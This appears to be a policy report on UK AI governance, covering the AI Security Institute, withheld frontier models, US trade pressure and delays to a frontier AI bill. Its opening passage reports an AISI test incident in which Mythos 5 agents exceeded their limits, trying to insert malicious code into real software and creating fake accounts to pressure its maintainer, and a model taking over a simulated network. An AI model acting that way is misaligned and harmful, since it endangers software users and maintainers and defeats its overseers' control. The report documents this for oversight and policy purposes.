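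AISI also tested whether Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, which required 32 steps. It was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. No staff or software defended the network, so the result is stronger evidence about poorly defended companies than about a bank with a security team.

Over four days in July, AISI ran 122 cyber tests in which agents based on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was its normal practice. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst of these, it tried to get malicious code into real software and created fake accounts to press the software's maintainer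 into accepting the code. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), AISI found that no real-world harm had resulted but called the incident serious.

AISI published a report within about ten days, tightened its isolation and monitoring, and stopped enabling internet access by default. It was more open than most organisations are about accidents they cause. The incident weakens the idea that a pre-release test can establish whether a model is safe, because AISI had already tested Mythos 5 by the time of the Lords debate, weeks before these runs. It also raises the awkward question of who oversees AISI, which handles models with their safeguards off and has no outside inspector.

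### Staff, money and legal status

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, many of them from AI companies and universities. Its recruitment pages have listed its funding as about £66 million a year, which was less than half of one per cent of DSIT's budget. The Cabinet Office described it as the best-funded body of its kind in the world, in a statement quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. AISI also reports more than £15 million in grants for outside research.

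Keeping staff is harder, because the companies whose models AISI tests can pay them several times as much. AISI's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had left by October 2026 and co-founded an organisation called Resolution.

AISI is legally part of a government department. No Act of Parliament set it up or protects its independence, so ministers can change its remit, move it or close it without a vote. Burnham did not need a vote to move AISI to the Cabinet Office in July. On 30 November, AISI's website still placed it in DSIT, on the page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

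In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833. Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors that year because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. But the Act that created the inspectors also gave them a right to enter the mills, and AISI has no equivalent right, although it has far more experts than the inspectorate had.

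### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. It would concentrate on security risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, with the National Cyber Security Centre. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

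Some critics saw the change as an attempt to please the new Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that ministers had explicitly excluded bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* focused on the defence partnership, which its researchers took as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier AI in its military and security services. They warned that these systems introduce cyber vulnerabilities of their own.

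Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. He was mostly right, as its published tests had already concentrated on weapons, cyber attacks, safeguards and autonomous behaviour. Ten days after the announcement, he wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the government had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so loss of control remained one of the risks under consideration.

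AISI continued some research on social effects after changing its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. In 2025 its researchers and academic colleagues published an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasiveness increased a model's effect on opinions by up to 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

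Bias testing is the real loss, though the institute had done little of it. An early progress report by the institute included a test for bias in the career advice that language models gave. Since February 2025 nobody in government has had the task of testing frontier models for bias before companies build products on them. Defenders can reasonably reply that the data protection and equality regulators already deal with discrimination and that a small team should spend its time on the worst dangers, but those regulators see a finished recruitment tool, not the foundation model beneath it.

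### The model that Britain did not get to test

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and the life sciences, to approved partners without AISI having tested it. The *Financial Times* broke the story about a week later, reporting that comparable American organisations had received access and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among US companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the FT's description of this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. That description seems to conflict with the MPs' findings of 2024, although this does seem to have been the first time for Anthropic.

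Anthropic gave no public reason for not giving AISI access to Mythos 5.1. In its launch announcement, it described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic. Its spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just the previous week, before its release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

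A fortnight later, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *Politico* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had examined them. The request made it harder to see Mythos 5.1 as a single company's decision about a single model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports a senior US official's explanation for the request, which was that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

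The White House is therefore the most likely reason for the restriction of Mythos 5.1 too. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) states that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. However, the *Politico* report concerned models launched three weeks later, and neither Anthropic nor the US government has publicly confirmed the link. Astra does not disprove the link, since American officials may have finished with that model in time.

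Commentators drew different lessons from the decision. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, so a model tested only in the United States may be tested less thoroughly. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, concluded that testing should be compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such decisions, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and thought it unserious for Britain to base a strategy on AISI for more than another two years. Compulsory testing would face the same problem. A British law could put pressure on Anthropic, but if the US government has told the company not to share a model, the company may choose to stay out of the British market.

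Parliament was also having trouble getting evidence from AISI. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to de Zoete to request evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The letter did not concern Mythos 5.1. Byrne complained that the date AISI had finally offered fell in the party conference recess, when members would be away, and asked for a reply by 15 September.

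De Zoete gave evidence on 13 October, as the programme for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows. The most senior official at the Cabinet Office and a director general from the business department appeared with him. Policy chiefs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave evidence in the hour before. The committee concluded in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a risk.

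The day before the hearing, Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access, ending the immediate dispute. The agreement followed a meeting of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, talks at the United Nations in New York and, according to the *Telegraph*, lobbying by Narayan. He told Bloomberg that he was "very confident" AISI could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

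It is less clear what AISI received. The only model Narayan named in his statement to Parliament was Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the September reports. He did not say whether AISI had since examined Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. On 3 December the Foreign Office answered a question about Anthropic by saying that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", without naming any (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*).

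In a letter to Byrne on 4 December, titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic said it greatly valued its work with AISI. The rest of the letter answered Byrne's inquiry about passages missing from a report by METR, an independent evaluation group, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic refused to give the committee the missing information, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. The company accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

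## The growth agenda and relations with the United States

American officials could hold up British testing in September 2026 because most companies that build frontier models are American. Matt Clifford had worried about this kind of dependence in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which he wrote at Peter Kyle's request. He wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with strong companies of its own in important parts of the industry. Otherwise, he argued, people in other countries might make all the big decisions about the technology. Starmer endorsed the plan when the government published it on 13 January 2025, and promised to take its 50 recommendations forward.

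### Clifford's recommendations

Clifford's most concrete target was to expand the capacity of the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and start-ups, at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected a pound spent on AI chips to buy eight times as much computing by then, so chips for a resource 20 times as large would cost only about two and a half times as much as the original ones. But he assumed that AI's computing needs would keep growing fourfold every year, or about a thousandfold in five years. On those figures, academics could train useful models on the expanded machines but would fall much further behind the frontier companies.

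Clifford expected private companies to build most of the country's new computing capacity. To attract them, he proposed AI Growth Zones, where the government would speed up planning approval and power supply for data centres. He favoured places that already had energy capacity, such as post-industrial towns. He also wanted the planned National Data Library to open at least five valuable public datasets to researchers and companies, and to collect new data in fields where Britain was already strong, such as health research.

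He thought Britain's light regulation gave it an advantage over other countries and advised ministers to preserve it. Apart from a proposal on copyright, which led to a long dispute, most of his advice on rules concerned regulators' incentives. He said ministers should fund regulators' AI skills, tell them to enable safe innovation, and require each one to report yearly on how it had helped AI-driven growth. The measures he suggested included how long a regulator took to issue guidance or decide on a licence, but not how much harm it prevented, so a regulator could do well on them while missing a biased recruitment tool.

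Clifford suggested that if regulators still held back, a central body could license trials of AI products, override sector rules and take on liability for the risks. The government's proposed AI Growth Lab is a more cautious version of this idea.

### Money announced and things built

In January 2026 ministers said they had met 38 of the 50 recommendations, in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026). The number sounds more impressive than it is, because several recommendations only asked the government to assess, explore or consider something. The government announced more money that October, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The main commitments from the two announcements were these:

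| Item | Money announced | Progress reported by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing | £2 billion to expand capacity twentyfold by 2030; £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh | Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, running since July 2025; sixfold expansion at Cambridge due that spring |
| AI Growth Zones | £28.2 billion of investment; £5 million of targeted funding for each zone | Five zones chosen |
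| National Data Library | More than £100 million | Guidelines for preparing data; a first call for proposals |
| Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies | Up to £500 million, then £60 million more in October | First investments, in data for drug discovery |
| AISI | £240 million, then £120 million more in October | More than 100 technical staff; 30 models tested |

Most of the public sums are budgets or ceilings, which ministers described as "committed", "earmarked" or "up to", so they are poor evidence of how much the government has spent. Some of the achievements also predate the plan. Sunak's government commissioned Isambard-AI in 2023, and Labour cancelled an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh in 2024 before funding its replacement a year later. In June 2026 ministers added a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, but *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*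 (Stan, 2026) gave 2030 as the supercomputer's arrival date.

The private investment figure is even less certain. Ministers credited the zones with "generating" £28.2 billion, but companies can still cancel data centres they have not built. Some have already done so, including OpenAI, which in April 2026 pulled out of its part of a separate £31 billion package of American investment. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, writes that the public largely opposes the building programme. The £28.2 billion and £31 billion totals also overlap, because OpenAI had planned to use a site in the north-east zone, so adding them would count some projects twice.

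Data centre operators measure capacity by the power their sites can draw. In September 2026 Narayan put Britain's total at about 1.4 gigawatts. Breese pointed out that DSIT had estimated 1.6 gigawatts two years earlier, and cited forecasts of between 3.3 and 6.3 gigawatts by 2030. The minister and the department may have counted different things, but ministers still had no clear public figure for the capacity they were trying to increase. The forecasts cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work.

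### How growth limits the rules

Part of the limit on regulators is set by law. Since 2017, many regulators have had a growth duty under section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015. They must consider, in particular, the importance of acting only when needed and proportionately. Ministers extended the duty to Ofcom in 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the data protection regulator a similar duty to consider innovation and competition.

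The growth duty does not override a regulator's other duties, so Ofcom can still fine a platform that breaks the law. It affects decisions where the regulator has a choice, such as whether to issue demanding new guidance on AI. A company that dislikes the guidance can ask a court whether the regulator properly considered growth, but someone who thinks the guidance is too weak cannot bring an equivalent claim under the white paper's voluntary principles.

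Ministers have put more pressure on regulators to support growth than the statute does. In December 2024 Starmer and two of his cabinet ministers asked the main regulators for ideas to raise growth. A month later, the chair of the competition regulator left after ministers intervened. This was one of the episodes behind the accusation, reported by Kirkwood, that Starmer's government was putting regulation at risk to look pro-business. With their 2026 letter, which included a request for AI plans from 19 regulators, Kendall and Kyle carried out much of what Clifford had proposed.

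Regulators' funding to supervise AI has not kept up with their instructions to promote it. The government's AI Capability Fund for regulators is worth £3.6 million, or about £190,000 each if those 19 regulators shared it equally. A separate £8.9 million fund supports regulators' broader innovation projects. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that the government had focused on the growth benefits of AI, though it credited ministers with important steps on national security.

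AISI has largely escaped this squeeze because ministers regard it as good for growth too. Clifford called its success a growing source of international influence, and HM Treasury presented the October security package as a way to give investors confidence to build in Britain. This argument has protected AISI's budget under two prime ministers. It also gives ministers a reason to avoid anything that might upset the companies AISI depends on. Clifford wrote that any regulation of frontier models should treat preserving the trust and collaboration AISI had built with those companies as a top priority.

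Under the October package, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models at a new biosecurity laboratory, a flagship government project. This gives the government another tie to two companies that a frontier AI law would cover, though the laboratory may well be worth having.

The growth agenda cannot fully explain the delay. In the same recommendation, Clifford told ministers that it was "essential to act quickly" to make clear how they would regulate frontier models. Companies can plan investments more easily around a known rule than a promised one. Ministers gave AISI the money he asked for but left the question of regulation open.

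### The Paris refusal and two American deals

On 11 February 2025, four weeks after the plan came out, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. About 60 signatories, including China, France and India, supported its call for inclusive and sustainable AI. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it short on practical detail about global governance and too weak on national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked excessive regulation of AI in his speech at the summit. Downing Street denied that it was following the American lead.

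The British explanation is plausible, because Britain had started this series of summits at Bletchley Park to deal with severe risks and the Paris text contained little about them. But the refusal came three days before AISI changed its name, and many observers saw both as gestures to Trump, though the timing is consistent with either explanation.

The first deal, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025, lowered some American tariffs, including those on British cars. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the United States kept a 10% tariff on most other British goods. Britain did not cut its digital services tax in return, although press reports had suggested it would. Instead, the two governments agreed to negotiate "an ambitious set of digital trade provisions", which postponed the arguments about technology.

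In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy. They promised to work together on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", wording that lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought could influence future British law. They also agreed that AISI and its American counterpart would cooperate on standards and exchange staff. American companies announced the £31 billion of investment alongside it, £22 billion of which was from Microsoft, according to RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*

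The United States suspended the deal within three months. ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* explained that the memorandum depended on "substantive progress" towards the May trade deal. The two sides were still arguing about farm products, the digital tax and online safety. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that talks had restarted. By late October, according to Kirkwood, the deal had been only partly revived, and the talks on tax and online safety had stalled. Burnham had suggested before taking office that he would end his predecessor's "tech boosterism", but his government continued the negotiations.

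### What Washington wants

American demands are clearest on the digital services tax. Since 2020 Britain has charged 2% on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax raises about £800 million a year and applies only to companies with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and £25 million from British users. American governments have argued that the tax singles out companies such as Google and Amazon. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on countries with such taxes (Ingham, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*).

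By August the administration was insisting that its tariff threat was "not a bluff", according to Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. Burnham's government then said it was willing to discuss the digital services tax and would replace it once countries had agreed a global solution, which is roughly what British ministers said when they introduced the tax.

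A White House memorandum of February 2025 threatened tariffs against foreign taxes and regulations that discriminate against American companies, and ordered officials to examine whether British or EU rules pushed those companies into restricting speech. This put pressure on the Online Safety Act, but the public record doesn't show which parts of the Act American negotiators want Britain to change. In September 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, made a broader complaint. He said Britain had wasted Brexit by aligning with EU-made rules and called this a problem for a trade deal, according to The Irish Times' *US says Britain not taking advantage of Brexit* (2026).

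The American request on AI testing was narrower. The White House wanted to examine new models before AISI did, which does not require Britain to give up testing. The delay to AISI's tests still matters a great deal, because a pre-release test is much less useful if it starts the day before release.

The evidence that Washington has shaped Britain's own AI rules is weaker. In July 2025 the Centre for European Reform (CER, 2025), a think tank, wrote that London "appears to have made concessions" on many American demands, citing Britain's publicised decisions not to follow EU approaches. But Sunak's government had already chosen to differ from the EU in 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Unnamed Labour sources told the press that the wish to align with Trump had helped delay the frontier AI bill in 2025. They may be right, but ministers who had just adopted Clifford's plan also had domestic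 reasons to delay.

### The case for alignment

Britain's need for American models is the best reason to stay close to Washington. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and the other leading Western developers are in the United States. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how quickly the US government can cut off foreigners' access to models. The British government needs some goodwill in Washington if it wants its hospitals, banks and cyber defenders to have the newest models and AISI to see them early.

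Britain sells roughly £60 billion of goods to the United States each year, so even a tariff far below 100% could cost exporters more than the tax brings in. Business groups also wanted the investment. In *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal*, the Confederation of British Industry called the deal a vote of confidence that could unlock billions.

Security cooperation strengthens the argument because American intelligence agencies can tell AISI about threats it can't detect itself, and AISI can share years of test results in return. Shared standards would also spare developers a second set of tests, and might make them more willing to give both governments proper access.

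### The case against

Alignment with the United States has so far given Britain little security. Britain had no AI law for American companies to complain about, but Washington still suspended the technology deal over food, tax and online safety. Canada's experience is worse, and it shows that a government that gives up a tax to end a threat has to expect new threats and demands. Canada dropped its 3% digital tax in June 2025 to keep trade talks going, according to Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy. Trump raised tariffs on Canadian goods five weeks later and broke off the talks that October.

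The investment may also deepen the dependence that Clifford wanted to reduce. Data centres that run on American chips and cloud software add computing power in Britain but leave control of the technology abroad. "The UK gets capacity; the U.S. gets the standard," an interviewee said in ITPro's *It's a strikingly unequal partnership*. In a letter published as Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), campaigners urged Burnham to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies.

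The Trade Justice Movement, a British coalition of campaign groups, made the most detailed case about regulation in *The Price of the Deal*, published in October 2026. The report examined how American-style digital trade rules would affect British policy in six areas, including AI safety. The coalition's main concern about AI was the clauses in recent American trade agreements that protect source code and algorithms. According to the summary in AFTINET's *New analysis shows the UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation at risk* (2026), these clauses would make it significantly harder to require safety tests, independent audits or information about how a system works. Broad rules against discrimination could also give American companies grounds to challenge the digital tax and the Online Safety Act.

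A trade agreement with the United States could limit Britain's ability to require tests of frontier AI, depending on how it is drafted. The two countries have not finished negotiating, so this forecast is based on other countries' agreements. A typical clause stops a government from demanding source code as a condition of letting a foreign company sell its software. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada makes an exception for a specific investigation or inspection, which would probably cover a regulator pursuing a complaint. It is less clear that the exception would cover a law requiring every frontier developer to submit to routine tests before release.

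Even then, AISI's usual tests reveal no source code, so a clause of this kind would be a bigger obstacle to an auditor who needed to examine a system's code or algorithms. The policy brief *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), from Oxford University's school of government, points out that nobody yet knows what an effective audit of a complex AI system will require, and advises against committing to trade rules that could prevent one. Britain has already taken some of this risk, because its 2020 trade agreement with Japan contains a source-code clause.

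Trade talks also escape much of the scrutiny that a bill receives. In July 2026 the US senator Elizabeth Warren accused AI companies of turning disputed regulatory questions into trade concessions that avoid public debate, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight*. British rules make this easier, because Parliament can delay a treaty but can't amend it, and ministers don't have to put a non-binding memorandum before Parliament.

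Britain could therefore accept a digital trade deal and still protect its freedom to legislate if ministers insisted on an explicit exception for testing and auditing AI. They would have a reasonable chance of getting one, since American officials want to examine the same models. Adding the exception after signing would be much harder, because the US government could treat any new British testing law as a breach.

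## The promised frontier AI bill and its postponements

Labour promised a law on frontier AI before Donald Trump returned to office and before these trade talks began. In its June 2024 manifesto, the party said it would make AI safe through "binding regulation" of the few companies that build the most powerful models. In the same sentence, it promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Ministers have acted on the deepfake promise, and Narayan said in his October 2026 speech that he was proud to have banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Two and a half years after the manifesto, ministers had not published even a draft of the frontier AI bill.

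### A small bill, promised soon

The commitment weakened within weeks. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the new government said that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it did not name an AI bill among those it planned to introduce. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls this wording "somewhat more tentative" than the manifesto's. Neither the speech nor the briefing notes published with it specified what the requirements would be, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

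On 26 July 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said "We remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation" and that the government would "shortly launch a consultation" on its proposals. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, quoted both statements more than a year later in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025), because the consultation had still not appeared. Without it, companies and critics had no official text to examine.

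Kyle told technology executives that summer that the bill would be short. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2024 that he had told them it would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. He assured them that it would not become a "Christmas tree" bill, to which MPs could add other rules. He repeated the two aims in public at a *Financial Times* conference on 6 November, the day after Trump won the American election, and said he would legislate within the next year. He also said the voluntary agreements were working, which made the bill sound less urgent.

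### What the bill was supposed to contain

Because ministers never published a text, people who argue about "the AI bill" are often arguing about different things. Some of its expected contents come from ministers' own statements and some only from the press:

| Subject | What ministers said publicly | What the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | The "handful" that develop the most powerful models | Developers of foundation models like the one behind ChatGPT |
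| Voluntary testing agreements | Kyle would make them legally binding | The same, as one of the bill's two aims |
| Safety data | Kyle would "require the Frontier AI labs to release" it | |
| AISI | Kyle would make it an arm's-length body | The same, as the other aim |
| Copyright | Part of a wider bill, from mid-2025 | The same |
| Compulsory tests before release | No public commitment | Starmer's ministers worked on them, according to The Guardian in September 2026 |

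Campaigners often ask for AISI to have a "statutory footing", but the phrase can mean two things. An Act of Parliament establishing the institute would protect it from ministers but would not by itself give it a right to see anyone's model. Kyle also used the phrase about the voluntary codes, and making those binding would put the duty on the companies.

Making the codes binding was also harder than it sounded. The companies' promise at Bletchley Park was so vague that the drafters would have had to supply all the detail. They would also have had to decide which releases the law would cover. A law covering models offered to British customers, for example, would not have applied to the American-only release of Mythos 5.1. Ministers never publicly explained how they would settle such questions.

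### The first delay, in early 2025

Observers had expected the bill by the end of 2024. By March 2025 they did not expect it before the summer, "if at all", according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). Anonymous Labour sources had told The Guardian in February that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump administration. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reported that Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, also worried that this was the reason and linked the delay to JD Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of European rules.

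Officially, the policy had not changed. The government said it was still committed to legislation, and the only date it had given was Kyle's "next year". So the claim that it first delayed the bill because of the United States rests on anonymous sources. The claim is plausible, because Britain had just refused to sign the Paris declaration and was about to negotiate over tariffs, but no minister confirmed it.

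### The second delay, and a much bigger bill

In June 2025 The Guardian reported that Kyle intended to introduce a "comprehensive" AI bill, covering both safety and copyright, in the next session of Parliament. This broader scope was the official reason for the new postponement, which would delay any AI law by at least a year. Kyle was then in a long dispute with the House of Lords, which kept amending a data bill to protect writers and musicians whose work AI companies use for training. A promise to deal with copyright in a later AI bill helped him get the data bill passed.

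It also turned the short bill he had described to executives into the kind he had told them to rule out. The original version would have affected a few companies that had already agreed to most of it in principle. The new one also had to settle a dispute between the technology and creative industries that ministers had spent a year trying and failing to resolve. The frontier testing law now had to wait for a decision on copyright, even though it did not depend on what that decision was.

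Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025) reported in July that Kyle had confirmed the postponement, and gave May 2026 as the likely date of the next King's Speech. That summer Lord Vallance, the science minister, told Parliament that the government remained committed to bringing forward AI legislation. Olney noticed that Kyle had used an identical sentence a year earlier.

In September 2025 Starmer moved Kyle to the business department and gave the technology job to Liz Kendall. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* listed the missing regulation among the problems she inherited. In his last week in the post, Kyle had told an audience at Mansion House that Britain could overtake its rivals by using AI to cut red tape. Olney asked in a written question when the government would consult on frontier AI. She received a general statement about working with regulators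 and no date.

### The 2026 King's Speech

The new session opened on 13 May 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's briefing document, *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), lists 37 bills, including three in draft. None of the 37 is an AI bill, and the King did not mention AI. The document does not explain what had happened to the comprehensive bill, its copyright part or the promise of 2024.

AI does appear in the notes on the Regulating for Growth Bill, which is about relaxing rules. The bill would let ministers temporarily suspend existing laws so that companies could test new products, including AI ones, under supervision. Ministers could then make successful changes permanent. The bill would also strengthen regulators' duty to promote growth. In support, the government claimed that nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders were considering moving abroad because of complicated regulation and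 a shortage of capital. In *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*, Figueiredo (2026) found the references to AI few and vague, and reported that industry groups liked the trials but still wanted to know what the wider rules would be.

In September 2026, after Starmer had left office, The Guardian reported that his ministers had worked on a law to make pre-release tests compulsory, but that the work had lapsed. If this is right, officials had gone further in private than Kyle had in public, where he spoke of making existing agreements binding. It would also mean that a lack of preparation was not the only reason the bill was missing in May. The government has published none of this work, so outsiders cannot judge how close it came to a usable bill.

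### Burnham's government narrows its answer

Andy Burnham's ministers began by saying that "nothing is off the table". In September 2026, Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, asked about their approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was still keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied having written to his Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. He said he had published an article in *The Times*, and he enclosed a copy as a statement of the government's approach.

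At Labour's party conference that month, he was much less open to a new law. He said at a *Politico* event that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). He argued that the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

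Both of his reasons are weak. John Buyers, the CMS lawyer, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from its owners but is probably not committing a crime. The government is spending heavily to end the shortage of data centres, and Narayan said at the same event that he wanted more capacity so that Britain could build up its own AI capability. Even a real ban on building such models in Britain would not affect the ones that British people use, because the companies that Labour had promised to regulate train almost all of those abroad.

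In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan again sounded more willing to legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, though he would not "look to law alone". He suggested a change to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals mainly with the operators of essential services. He also argued that the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download, meant Britain could not isolate itself. This is a serious objection to a purely national law, although most of the models that AISI had been struggling to access were closed.

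By the end of November Burnham himself was warning of a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI systems could build their successors without human control. He had just confirmed a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and said that its speed suggested the attackers had used AI. Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" on which he wanted countries to agree:

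- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the technology serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham hoped to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and set up a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. The second and third guardrails are close to what Kyle had planned to require by law. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, but he did not announce a bill requiring them to accept it. "Principles are not laws," the political editor Shehab Khan said the next day in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026).

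Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the clearest refusal on 6 December. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Asked about AI regulation on the BBC, Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). If Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models", he said, "that would be counterproductive". He added that this was "not something any one country could pass a law for" (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026).

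The press disagreed about what he had rejected. Business Quarter took him to be refusing compulsory tests, while Corbett and Faisal described a refusal to slow AI down by law. His argument is much stronger against slowing AI down by law than against compulsory tests. Britain can't slow down work in California or Beijing, but it can set conditions for selling a product in Britain, as it does with medicines made abroad.

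The risk of losing access is harder to dismiss, since the American government had already cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June for its own reasons. But the main American companies still sell their models in the EU, where duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The EU is a far larger market than Britain, however, so companies have more reason to accept its rules.

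### How Parliament kept the subject alive

The only detailed AI bills before Parliament in these years came from outside the government. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023, while his party was in power. It would have created an AI Authority to look for gaps in the law, make regulators' approaches consistent and accredit independent auditors. It would also have put the white paper's five principles into law. The bill would have required businesses that developed or used AI to appoint a responsible officer, and anyone training an AI system to give the authority a record of the third-party data they used.

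Unlike the bill Labour promised, Holmes's bill would have covered a recruitment agency using a screening tool as well as OpenAI, and it had no special tests for frontier models. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell later that month when Parliament broke up for the general election. Holmes introduced it again on 4 March 2025 and complained that the government had sided "with the US and Big Tech". The second bill never got government time and fell when the session ended in spring 2026.

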